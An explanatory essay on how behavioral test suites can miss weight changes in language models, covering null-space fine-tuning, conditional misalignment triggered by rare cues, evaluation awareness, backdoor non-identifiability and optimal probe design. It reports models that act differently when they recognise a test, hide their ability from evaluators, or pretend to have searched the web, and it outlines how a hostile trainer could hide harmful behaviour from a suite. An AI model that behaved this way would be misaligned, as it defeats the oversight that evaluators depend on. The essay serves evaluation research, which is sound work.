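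After taking logarithms, each test is one row of a matrix that acts on the exponents. The tests determine all n exponents exactly when the rows span the n-dimensional space, which requires at least n tests. They determine a particular exponent exactly when its coordinate vector is a linear combination of the rows. This is the same escape condition as before, with exponents in place of weights. Making a test stronger multiplies its row by a number, so the span doesn't change. Similarly, changing the second probe of the three-weight model to (100, 100, 0) would still leave the third weight unobservable.

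The theorem covers only policies of this power-law form. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that for any other policy, the ratio between the answers also depends on the starting values. They ran all three tests on only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its policy did not have this form. Halving the ruler's scale implied an exponent of +0.33, and doubling it implied −0.31. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that the theorem describes real models. The point about stronger probes still holds for small weight changes, because it relies on linear algebra and the first-order approximation is linear.

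### Training a model while chosen outputs stay fixed

Methods that train inside a null space suggest that ordinary training can find useful weight changes that don't affect a test suite's results, which makes such changes more than a minor concern. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, GuardSpace, to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals.

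GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the model and records the activations that enter each linear layer. It then uses a projection matrix to restrict the layer's update to directions in which those activations have no component. For example, if the harmful prompts produce only the activations (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the update can change how the layer responds to the third coordinate by any amount without changing its output on those prompts. If every updated layer obeys this constraint, each passes the same values to the next, so the model's output on those prompts stays the same however large the updates are.

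Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems mixed with 10% unsafe examples. They then used a classifier to evaluate the model's responses to unseen malicious prompts.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful responses | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

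Math accuracy doubled while the rate of harmful responses barely changed. A tester who ran only a refusal suite would have seen little sign that the model had changed. The hidden change here was an improvement, but a hostile trainer could build the projection from the suite's prompts and train harmful behavior into the remaining space.

The experiments also give some idea of how large that space is. When Zhang and colleagues built the projection from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of responses to new malicious prompts were harmful. With more than 220 prompts, the figure fell to between 4% and 6% and stayed there. This suggests that harmful requests share much of their internal representation, and that a moderately large refusal suite covers many requests it doesn't contain. But the unsafe examples in the training data were not designed to exploit the remaining gaps, and a trainer who looked for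 those gaps might find more.

The idea came from model editing. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed thousands of facts in a model while trying to leave the rest alone. They used 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate which activations the preserved knowledge uses, then projected every edit onto the null space of those activations. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treated any below 0.01 as zero. The preserved facts can therefore still weakly activate the "null" directions, and a large enough edit along them can disturb those facts.

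The protection weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits, where 99% of the edits to Llama3-8B took hold. At 5,000 edits, only 49% did, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. They suggest that the null space may fill up, although GPT-J, an older model, recovered to 98% at 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The method also largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers have a different structure.

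After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score for leaving closely related facts alone fell from 89% to 69% on one of the two benchmarks. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their scores on tests comparing the probabilities of two answers matched those in the original paper. They couldn't rule out a fault in the published code. If the editing caused the incoherence, these tests would not have detected the damage because they didn't examine the text the models wrote.

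### Does safety have its own directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for a small subspace containing all the harmful directions and did not find one. Such a subspace would make testing simpler, because a tester could find it once and choose probes to cover it.

Researchers took the strongest directions in the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training as the candidate subspace. They then fine-tuned the safe model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in this subspace. Compared with random subspaces that kept as much of the update, the candidate subspace made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful, so its directions strongly affected behavior in general.

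Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. When they compared the dominant directions of different updates, the harmful update overlapped more with the useful one than with the reverse of safety training. Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always resemble each other more than they resembled those from mathematics problems.

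Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defenses built on projections are unlikely to reduce harm without a similar loss of usefulness. GuardSpace's projection cut harmful responses from 52% to 3.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. These results may not conflict, because the two methods use different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates by the strongest directions of an earlier weight change, while GuardSpace keeps updates out of the directions that particular harmful prompts activate. Even if a layer with thousands of dimensions has no region reserved for safety, it can have enough other directions to learn arithmetic without changing how it processes a few hundred prompts.

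A harmful update that uses the same strong directions as ordinary learning will probably also change ordinary outputs, which makes it easier for a tester to notice. But the overlap also means that there is no short list of safety directions to monitor, so H has to come from actual safety-relevant inputs. Even when the dominant directions overlap heavily, a harmful change can escape the tests if just one direction affects a harmful output but no recorded output.

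### When narrow training spreads

Most people who fine-tune a model don't try to keep its outputs on a test suite fixed, and their training often changes behavior unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA training on clean mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful responses from 2.4% to 8.8%. When 5% of the training data was unsafe examples, the rate rose to 40.8%. A refusal suite would have detected this contamination, but a test of mathematical accuracy would not have, since accuracy was 24.6% with clean data and 27.2% with the unsafe examples.

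Editing facts had similar side effects. Suresh and Hariharan tested edited models on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits. None of the edits concerned refusals or reading. The BoolQ drop would have given a tester strong evidence that something was wrong, even without any safety questions. The weaker models changed less on XSTest, but their scores started lower and had less room to fall.

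This kind of spread makes some harmful changes easier to detect than the size of the null space would suggest. An ordinary update tends to have a large component along directions that affect many outputs at once, since it is neither random nor fitted to the suite. A varied suite therefore has a good chance of detecting harm that nobody anticipated. The variety matters because a suite limited to the task being trained would have missed the damage in the mathematics example.

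A trainer can also suppress the side effects of fine-tuning. On the clean mathematics data, GuardSpace held harmful responses to 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ordinary LoRA. The method is intended to prevent harm, but if a hostile trainer applied the same constraint to a suite's prompts, it would remove the side effects that might have alerted a tester to a harmful change.

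## What if the harmful behavior appears only under conditions the suite lacks?

The matrices W and H describe small changes around the baseline weights. A large change can escape both, even when the list of safety-relevant inputs contains the right question. Suppose the toy refusal model also has one hidden neuron, so that the log-odds of refusal are

−3 + 6u₁ − w₃ · ReLU(u₁ + u₃ − b),

where u₁ is 1 for a toxin question, as before, and u₃ is 1 if the question mentions fishing. At the baseline, w₃ = 0 and b = 3. The neuron is off for every question, because u₁ + u₃ is never more than 2. A slight change in w₃ or b therefore does nothing, even on a toxin question about fishing. Both δᵀWδ and δᵀHδ are zero.

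Now suppose w₃ = 12 and b = 1.5. On a toxin question about fishing, the neuron outputs 0.5, the log-odds fall from 3 to −3, and refusals fall from 95% to 5%. On every other question, the neuron stays off and the model answers exactly as before. If the suite has no toxin question about fishing, repeating the suite or recording its outputs in more detail won't reveal the change.

### A rare feature of the input

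Conditional behavior can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to recipes.

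The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

Another experiment used training data that mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was flawed code. Models trained first on flawed code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could also pass the standard questions but misbehave when the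 prompt resembled code.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but its mixture of good and bad training examples is ordinary. Any bad examples in a developer's training data will be far outnumbered by good ones.

### Signs of being tested

Many test prompts are easy to recognize as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

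A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple linear classifier could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts using the activations of each of six open models. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of responses contained no sign that the model thought it was in a test, and the classifier's score for a prompt barely predicted which responses did. So a tester can't rule out recognition just because the outputs don't mention testing. Frequent remarks about testing are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model commented on being tested so often.

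*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model with a marker behavior that does depend on such signs. The marker became more common when a sentence in the system prompt called the scenario an evaluation, and fell close to zero when a sentence said it was not one. Telling the model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

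A model that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions more readily than it would in real use, so the test overestimates the risk. If a model behaves well because it recognizes an alignment test, the test underestimates the risk.

### Santos-Grueiro's non-identifiability result

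Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the problem in general form:

1. The hypothesis space contains all the ways the model might behave. Each hypothesis gives the probability of every response, given the conversation so far and any sign that a test is under way.
2. The evaluation regime is the test procedure, which can reach only a finite set of conversation histories.
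3. Two hypotheses, A and B, give the same response probabilities on every history in that set, for every sign that can occur during testing.
4. A and B differ on some history outside the set.

The probability of a complete test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's responses, averaged over the signs that might be present. Every factor is the same under A and B, so every transcript and every score computed from transcripts is equally likely under both, and repeating the test can't distinguish A from B.

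Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always line the bridge, but in real use they are missing half the time. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

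The theorem assumes that a pair like A and B exists, which requires a sufficiently rich hypothesis space. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proof doesn't require the model to recognize tests, though the pair is easier to imagine if it does.

The richness assumption fails in the original toy model with two weights. There, the log-odds on an English and a French toxin question determine both weights, and therefore the answer to every other question, so no second hypothesis agrees on those two questions and differs elsewhere. Adding the fishing neuron creates such a hypothesis. The assumption is very plausible for large language models because they have far more weights than any suite has recorded outputs.

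The theorem does not show whether training tends to produce hypotheses like B. To show that a real model can have a conditional policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. With the exact announcements used in training, the model chose the right label on every new question. With paraphrased announcements, it did so in 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of those outputs contained no valid label, and only one of the 1,440 paraphrased deployment announcements produced "comply".

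The model had evidently learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to the general idea of deployment. This proves that such conditional behavior can exist, but it is weak evidence that models easily learn to misbehave whenever they are deployed, particularly since the researcher deliberately trained in the condition and the "behavior" was a harmless label.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests and in use can diverge. Let R be whether the model is in a test or in use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The total variation distance between its behavior in the two settings, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most

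√(2 · I(Z; R)),

where the mutual information I measures how much Z reveals about R. If Z reveals 0.005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), no behavior can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the model can always tell, the information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the bound is above 1, so it permits any difference. The detection rates that Williams and colleagues measured for traditional evaluations imply at least 0.55 nats, which also puts the bound above 1. For those tests, then, it gives no reassurance at all.

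### What an evaluator can tell apart

A suite may contain the right input and still miss the behavior if the evaluator can't distinguish a bad answer from a good one. Mahran (2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Each agent, whether a person or a model, has a partition that groups inputs it can't tell apart into cells. The agent must judge all the inputs in a cell the same way.

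An examinee can hide a distinction that the evaluator can't draw, but can't fake one that the evaluator is able to check. Suppose an evaluator can tell red from green but not scarlet from crimson. An examinee who can distinguish all three colors can hide the finer distinction by calling both scarlet and crimson "red". But an examinee who confuses red with green has to give the same answer to both, so the evaluator will notice after showing one of each.

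Mahran formalizes this with an echo test, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks identical to it. If each set of messages that the evaluator can't tell apart includes a possible reply, an examinee can pass on every input if and only if it can draw all of the evaluator's distinctions. No other test that this evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions the examinee draws. Passing therefore shows that the examinee can draw at least the evaluator's distinctions, but not whether it can draw more. Harder questions don't raise this minimum, but a more discerning evaluator can.

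A suite can show that a weight change gave a model a new ability, but it cannot show that the change didn't unless the tester assumes the model is cooperating. Treating failure as a sign of concealment adds a further error, because it flags honest models and can miss one that is hiding its ability. If the evaluator tests every input, every model that is truly weaker than the evaluator will fail the echo test on at least one, while a stronger model that perfectly imitates the evaluator's level will pass on all of them.

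The theory is about distinctions rather than skill. A program that copies its input passes the echo test even though it can't do anything useful. Mahran also proves only that suitable replies exist. A real model would have to determine what the evaluator can't see and then produce those replies.

Behavioral tests therefore cannot distinguish a model that exactly imitates a weaker one from the weaker model itself. If the imitation is exact on every possible input, the model is no more dangerous in use than the weaker one, at least until someone changes its weights. A model with fixed weights can do harm that the weaker one wouldn't only if the imitation stops on some input, and the tester again has to find that input. Deliberately changing the weights may also break the imitation. Mahran cites experiments by Cameron Tice and colleagues in which adding random noise to the weights raised the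 scores of models told to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate of risk can be when behavior depends on a hidden condition, which the paper calls latent context conditioning. The condition holds on at most a fraction ε of test inputs but on at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. When it doesn't hold, the unsafe model's outputs match a safe model's exactly. When it does, the average loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1, differs by L. A tester runs m random test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever the method of estimation, its expected error on at least one of the two models is no less than

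(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs meets the condition. The safe and unsafe models then produce the same data, so the tester has to give both the same risk estimate, although their true risks differ by at least δL.

Suppose a condition holds for half of the inputs in use but only one test input in 1,000, and let L be 1. After 300 tests, the bound is 0.093, or about 9 percentage points of risk. After 3,000 tests, it falls to 0.006. By then the tester has about a 95% chance of having seen the condition at least once, as the 3/p rule implies.

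A second theorem covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. In the worst case, the inputs that meet the condition are scattered so that every query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. The lower bound on the error after m queries is then (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same ε and L, this is only 0.0002 after 100 queries. The bound is so small because inputs scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. The theorem shows that no method of choosing queries makes these inputs easier to find, but it doesn't show that a large risk could remain hidden.

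According to earlier work described in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), no efficient black-box test can tell certain modified models from clean ones. This holds if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume.

### How likely are such conditions in practice?

These results concern what is possible, and none estimates how often it happens. Srivastava writes that the bounds "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning". They rule out a guarantee that black-box testing will work for every model, but they don't show that it will probably fail for a particular one.

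Many real conditions are also easy to guess. One of Srivastava's everyday examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. A tester could think of snow without any theory of identifiability. Anyone who had looked through Dubiński and colleagues' training data would have thought of asking about fish or Python. Other cues are less obvious. One proposed remedy for emergent misalignment is to add to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behavior acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that after this training, instructions of a similar form could set off misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

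A secret phrase is far harder to find than a condition that is common in real traffic. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possibilities. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 200,000 years. But if the condition occurs in 1% of real traffic, a random sample of 300 real prompts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including it at least once, even if the tester doesn't know what the condition is.

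A tester may not see the behavior even when the suite includes the condition. Suppose that 1% of prompts mention fishing and that the model misbehaves on 8.7% of those, as the recipe model did when someone was bored on a fishing trip. The overall rate is then 0.087%, and the tester needs about 3,400 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one bad response. A tester who guesses the cue and asks only that question needs to ask it 33 times for the same chance.

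### Sampling from real use

If a random sample of real prompts produces no bad responses, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs in the traffic they came from, even if nobody has thought of what triggers it. The limit holds as long as the tester recognizes a bad response and the model behaves as it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach on several GPT-5 models. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next response. They used the rate of each kind of misbehavior in these responses to predict its rate after release. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations.

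Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Many of the rates had barely moved, and on those the method's errors were larger than the change. But it beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had shifted.

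The replayed conversations also contained fewer signs of testing. On all three of the paper's measures, GPT-5.2 recognized or reasoned about a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Some real requests, such as homework questions, also look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks are the same in testing and in use, a task that makes the model suspect a test will do so in both, so these requests needn't make the comparison invalid.

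Predictions for individual behaviors can still be badly wrong. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live one. Such differences are hard to avoid when the model uses tools, because a replayed conversation may depend on files or websites that have since changed.

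Outsiders have less data because the developer holds the conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the predictions using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Sampling is weakest at catching rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Usage also changes after release, as people find new applications and developers connect new tools. Someone who knows a secret phrase can start using it the day after the test, however rare it was in past traffic.

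## Which probes best reveal a change of unknown kind?

Random samples of real conversations show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but a small weight change only slightly affects its responses to most ordinary prompts. A tester looking for an unknown change can do better by choosing the prompts. Engineers call this input design, which means choosing inputs whose outputs give the most information about what they want to learn.

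### Persistent excitation

An input has to vary to be informative. Suppose a system's output is

y(t) = a·u(t) + b·u(t − 1),

where u is the input and a and b are unknown. If an engineer holds the input at 1, every output is a + b, so the engineer can't notice a change that raises a and lowers b by the same amount. A single pulse, 1 followed by zeros, produces first a and then b. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to stir every direction in which the system might differ.

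The exact definition uses a Hankel matrix, whose columns are the runs of k successive inputs. The input is persistently exciting of order k if its rows are linearly independent. For the input 1, 1, 1, 1 and k = 2, both rows are (1, 1, 1), so the input fails. For 1, 0, 0, 1, the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it passes.

Willems' fundamental lemma applies to linear systems whose inputs can steer the whole state. If the input is persistently exciting of high enough order, one experiment provides enough data to work out every input–output record of a chosen length that the system could produce. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, prove the converse by constructing, for any input that falls short of that order, a system of the same size for which the data are inadequate. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026),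 when there is only one input channel, an input of too low an order typically fails for some starting state, and if the order is lower still, it fails for every starting state.

An engineer who already knows the system can use a shorter experiment. In an example from Shakouri and colleagues, the system repeats its input two steps later, and the three inputs 1, 0, 0 are enough. An input sequence that works for every steerable system of that size needs at least five steps. A tester who must choose probes before an unknown change happens also needs inputs that work whatever the system turns out to be, and so must use more queries.

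For a language model, the counterpart of persistent excitation is a Gramian with full rank, because separate prompts don't interact as successive inputs to a physical system do. The prompts also have to switch neurons on and off. *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions* (2022) simulates a controller that learns the weights of four neurons while it steers a system along a path. The estimated weights converged to the true ones when the path crossed every neuron's on–off boundary. When the path missed some boundaries, the controller still followed it perfectly, but the estimates stayed wrong.

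Depth makes the condition harder to meet. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the hidden layers of trained networks tend to carry low-dimensional signals, and shows why this happens in deep linear networks. When the signals are low-dimensional, the later layers receive only a few independent inputs, however varied the prompts are.

### Scoring a set of probes

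Rank alone doesn't say which of two suites is better. Statisticians compare experiments by summarizing the Fisher information matrix F in a single number, and Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, sets out the usual choices:

- the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and measures total sensitivity;
- the determinant, which is their product. Maximizing it (D-optimality) minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the parameters;
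- the smallest eigenvalue. Maximizing it (E-optimality) makes the least visible direction as visible as possible.

According to *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), engineers who identify robots' physical parameters use the last two, along with A-optimality, which minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimates. The paper adds a score for how well an experiment separates each parameter from the others. A tester who only wants to notice a change doesn't need that separation, because it doesn't matter which weight moved.

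If a change δ to a model's d weights has length 1 and a random direction, the average of δᵀFδ is the trace of F divided by d. The trace therefore measures the average signal from a random change. The smallest eigenvalue of F is the weakest signal that any change of length 1 can give.

In the earlier example, the model has three weights, the probes are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the noise has variance 1. The tester can run one more probe.

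| Added probe | Trace | Determinant | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0.382 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 | 0.308 |

Adding the probe (2, 0, 0) raises the trace by 4 but leaves changes to the third weight invisible. Adding (0, 0, 1) raises the trace by only 1 but makes changes in every direction visible. A tester who maximized the trace would choose (2, 0, 0) every time, however many more probes they could add.

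(2, 0, 0) scores lowest on both the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue. The other two probes tie on the determinant, but (0, 0, 1) scores higher than (1, 1, 1) on the smallest eigenvalue. A tester who knows the least visible direction needs about 16 repeats of the suite to detect a change of length 1 in that direction with 80% power if the added probe is (0, 0, 1), and about 20 if it is (1, 1, 1).

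### Restricting the design to plausible changes

For a large language model, every practical suite records far fewer outputs than there are weights, so the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue are both zero and can't be used to rank suites. The trace still differs between suites, but it doesn't account for the weight changes that each suite can't detect.

A design therefore has to concentrate on plausible changes. Suppose a developer has kept 50 past updates to a model, from fine-tuning, quantization and safety training, and uses them as the columns of a matrix P. The matrix PᵀFP is only 50 × 50, and a suite with 50 or more well-chosen outputs can give it full rank. Its smallest eigenvalue then provides a useful guarantee, but only for combinations of those 50 updates. To measure how each update affects the outputs for every candidate prompt, the developer needs two runs per update with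 slightly perturbed weights, or 100 runs in all.

A less strict approach weights directions instead of excluding them. If plausible changes average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, the average of δᵀFδ is the trace of FΣ. Tarek derives the same weighted trace from the expected difference between a modeler's beliefs before and after an experiment, with the covariance of the prior beliefs as Σ. In the three-weight model, suppose changes to the third weight are typically three times as large as changes to the other two. Then (0, 0, 1) adds 9 to the weighted trace and (2, 0, 0) adds 4, so the probe that covers the blind spot now scores higher. If changes to the third weight were only twice as large as the others, the two probes would tie.

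Input design also has a circularity problem. *The explicit constraint force method for optimal experimental design* (2026) observes that designing a truly optimal experiment requires knowing the system's response in advance, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the experiment. Change detection partly avoids this problem because a developer can compute F from the baseline weights before anything changes. The resulting design is optimal for small changes to those weights but may be poor for large ones. A customer without the weights can't compute F at all.

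### When a good design exposes a bad model

Designing probes only for plausible changes requires an assumption about what can change, and good designs make errors in such assumptions matter more. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, found this effect in sloppy models from biology.

Their first case is a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to a growth factor. The model fitted the original data well, but those data left some parameters uncertain by a factor of a million. Other researchers had selected five experiments from about 164,000 candidates, adding one at a time to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. They expected the five together to determine every parameter to within 10%.

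White and colleagues simulated those five experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter model, which stood in for reality, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. The total squared error, in units of the noise, was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000, whereas an adequate model would have had an error of about 7,000. The fit still constrained the parameters to within about 40%, but the model could no longer predict anything useful.

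The smaller model left out mechanisms whose effects had been too weak to matter in the original experiments, but the new experiments amplified weak effects, including these. The same thing happened with real data on DNA repair in irradiated mice. When the researchers added experiments chosen by optimal design, the estimated error of a six-parameter model rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the experimental noise, and the model could no longer predict an effect it had previously reproduced. They advise choosing only experiments that the model describes accurately, but concede that it is often hard to know in advance which those are.

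A tester who has a language model's weights can use the network itself, but still has to approximate the possible changes and the noise. Probes tuned to weak directions may also respond to things the tester left out, such as a different graphics processor or a new hidden instruction. If the aim is only to notice that something has changed, a response to an unforeseen change is useful. But noise that the tester left out causes false alarms, and an estimate of which update took place could be badly wrong. Measuring the noise on the chosen probes is therefore safer than assuming it matches the noise on ordinary prompts.

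### Sensitive samples

An early method for building probes came from image classification. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud service and later wants to check whether anyone has altered it. The customer has a copy of the original but can only send images to the deployed version and read its answers.

The customer wants an image x whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights W change by Δ, so the quantity to maximize is

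|f(W + Δ, x) − f(W, x)|².

To first order, output i changes by gᵢᵀΔ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The square of this change is |gᵢ|² |Δ|² cos²φᵢ, where φᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and Δ. The customer doesn't know Δ, and therefore doesn't know the angle. He and colleagues drop the angle and maximize

S(x) = Σ |gᵢ(x)|², summed over the outputs.

Dropping the angle is reasonable on average. If Δ points in a random direction among s weights, cos²φᵢ averages 1/s, so the expected squared response is |Δ|²S(x)/s. S(x) is the trace of JᵀJ for that image, so using S(x) alone applies the trace criterion to one probe at a time.

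To find a sensitive sample, the method starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise S. It keeps every pixel within the valid range and stops before the image looks noticeably different. In the experiments, S covered only the last layer's weights, because every attack the researchers considered altered that layer.

S shares the trace's weakness, because several images can all have a high S and still leave the same neurons inactive, which leaves the same weights untested. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 sensitive samples and select a few, each time adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet activated. For a face-recognition network, ten selected images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

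In one test, an attacker retrained a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs while leaving other signs alone. The test recorded only the classifier's top label. Two ordinary images revealed the change in 10.6% of trials. Two sensitive samples chosen at random revealed it in 92.9%, and two chosen for neuron coverage revealed it in nearly all. Rounding a different classifier's weights from 32 bits to 8 was harder to detect. One sensitive sample detected it half the time, and ten were needed to reach a detection rate of 99.96%.

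Several features of this setting don't carry over to language models. A tester can change pixels by tiny amounts but can't adjust a prompt smoothly, because it consists of whole tokens. He et al. had no false alarms, because their classifiers always gave the same answer to the same image. The method also requires the original weights to compute the gradients. Chauvin et al. (2026) note that two later methods for language models, ESF and TRAP, likewise need access to a reference model's internals.

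### Why a tie is so sensitive

The same paper shows how to find sensitive probes without access to the model's weights. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. It samples the model's first output token at a very low temperature.

The softmax formula divides the logits by the temperature T, which adds a factor of 1/T² to the Fisher matrix for one sampled token:

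F = (1/T²) Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Cooling the model has two opposite effects. It increases the factor 1/T², because a given shift in the logits now changes the log-odds by more. It also makes the top token nearly certain, which shrinks the matrix in the middle.

With two tokens whose logits differ by a gap g, one draw carries this much information about the gap:

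p(1 − p)/T², with p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)).

| Temperature | Tied tokens (g = 0) | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At a tie, p stays at ½ whatever the temperature, so the information is 0.25/T², which grows without limit as T approaches zero. With a gap of 1, p(1 − p) shrinks about as fast as exp(−1/T), which falls much faster than 1/T² rises, so the information approaches zero.

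Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version. If one token has the highest logit, the information about any weight change tends to zero as the temperature T falls to zero. If k tokens tie for the highest logit, each one's probability tends to 1/k and the middle matrix approaches a fixed value. The factor 1/T² then makes the information diverge, unless the weight change moves all the tied logits by the same amount to first order.

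Suppose a weight change shifts the logit gap between two tokens by 0.01, and the tester knows the baseline probabilities and the direction of the shift. At temperature 0.1, the formula for the best possible test gives about 2,500 queries for 80% power if the tokens start out tied, and about 13.6 million if they start with a gap of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduces the number for tied tokens to about 25.

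Lowering the temperature helps only up to a point, because most ties are approximate. For a gap g, the information is greatest at a temperature of about g/2.4, where it equals 0.44/g². As the temperature falls further, the model samples the leading token almost every time and the sensitivity disappears.

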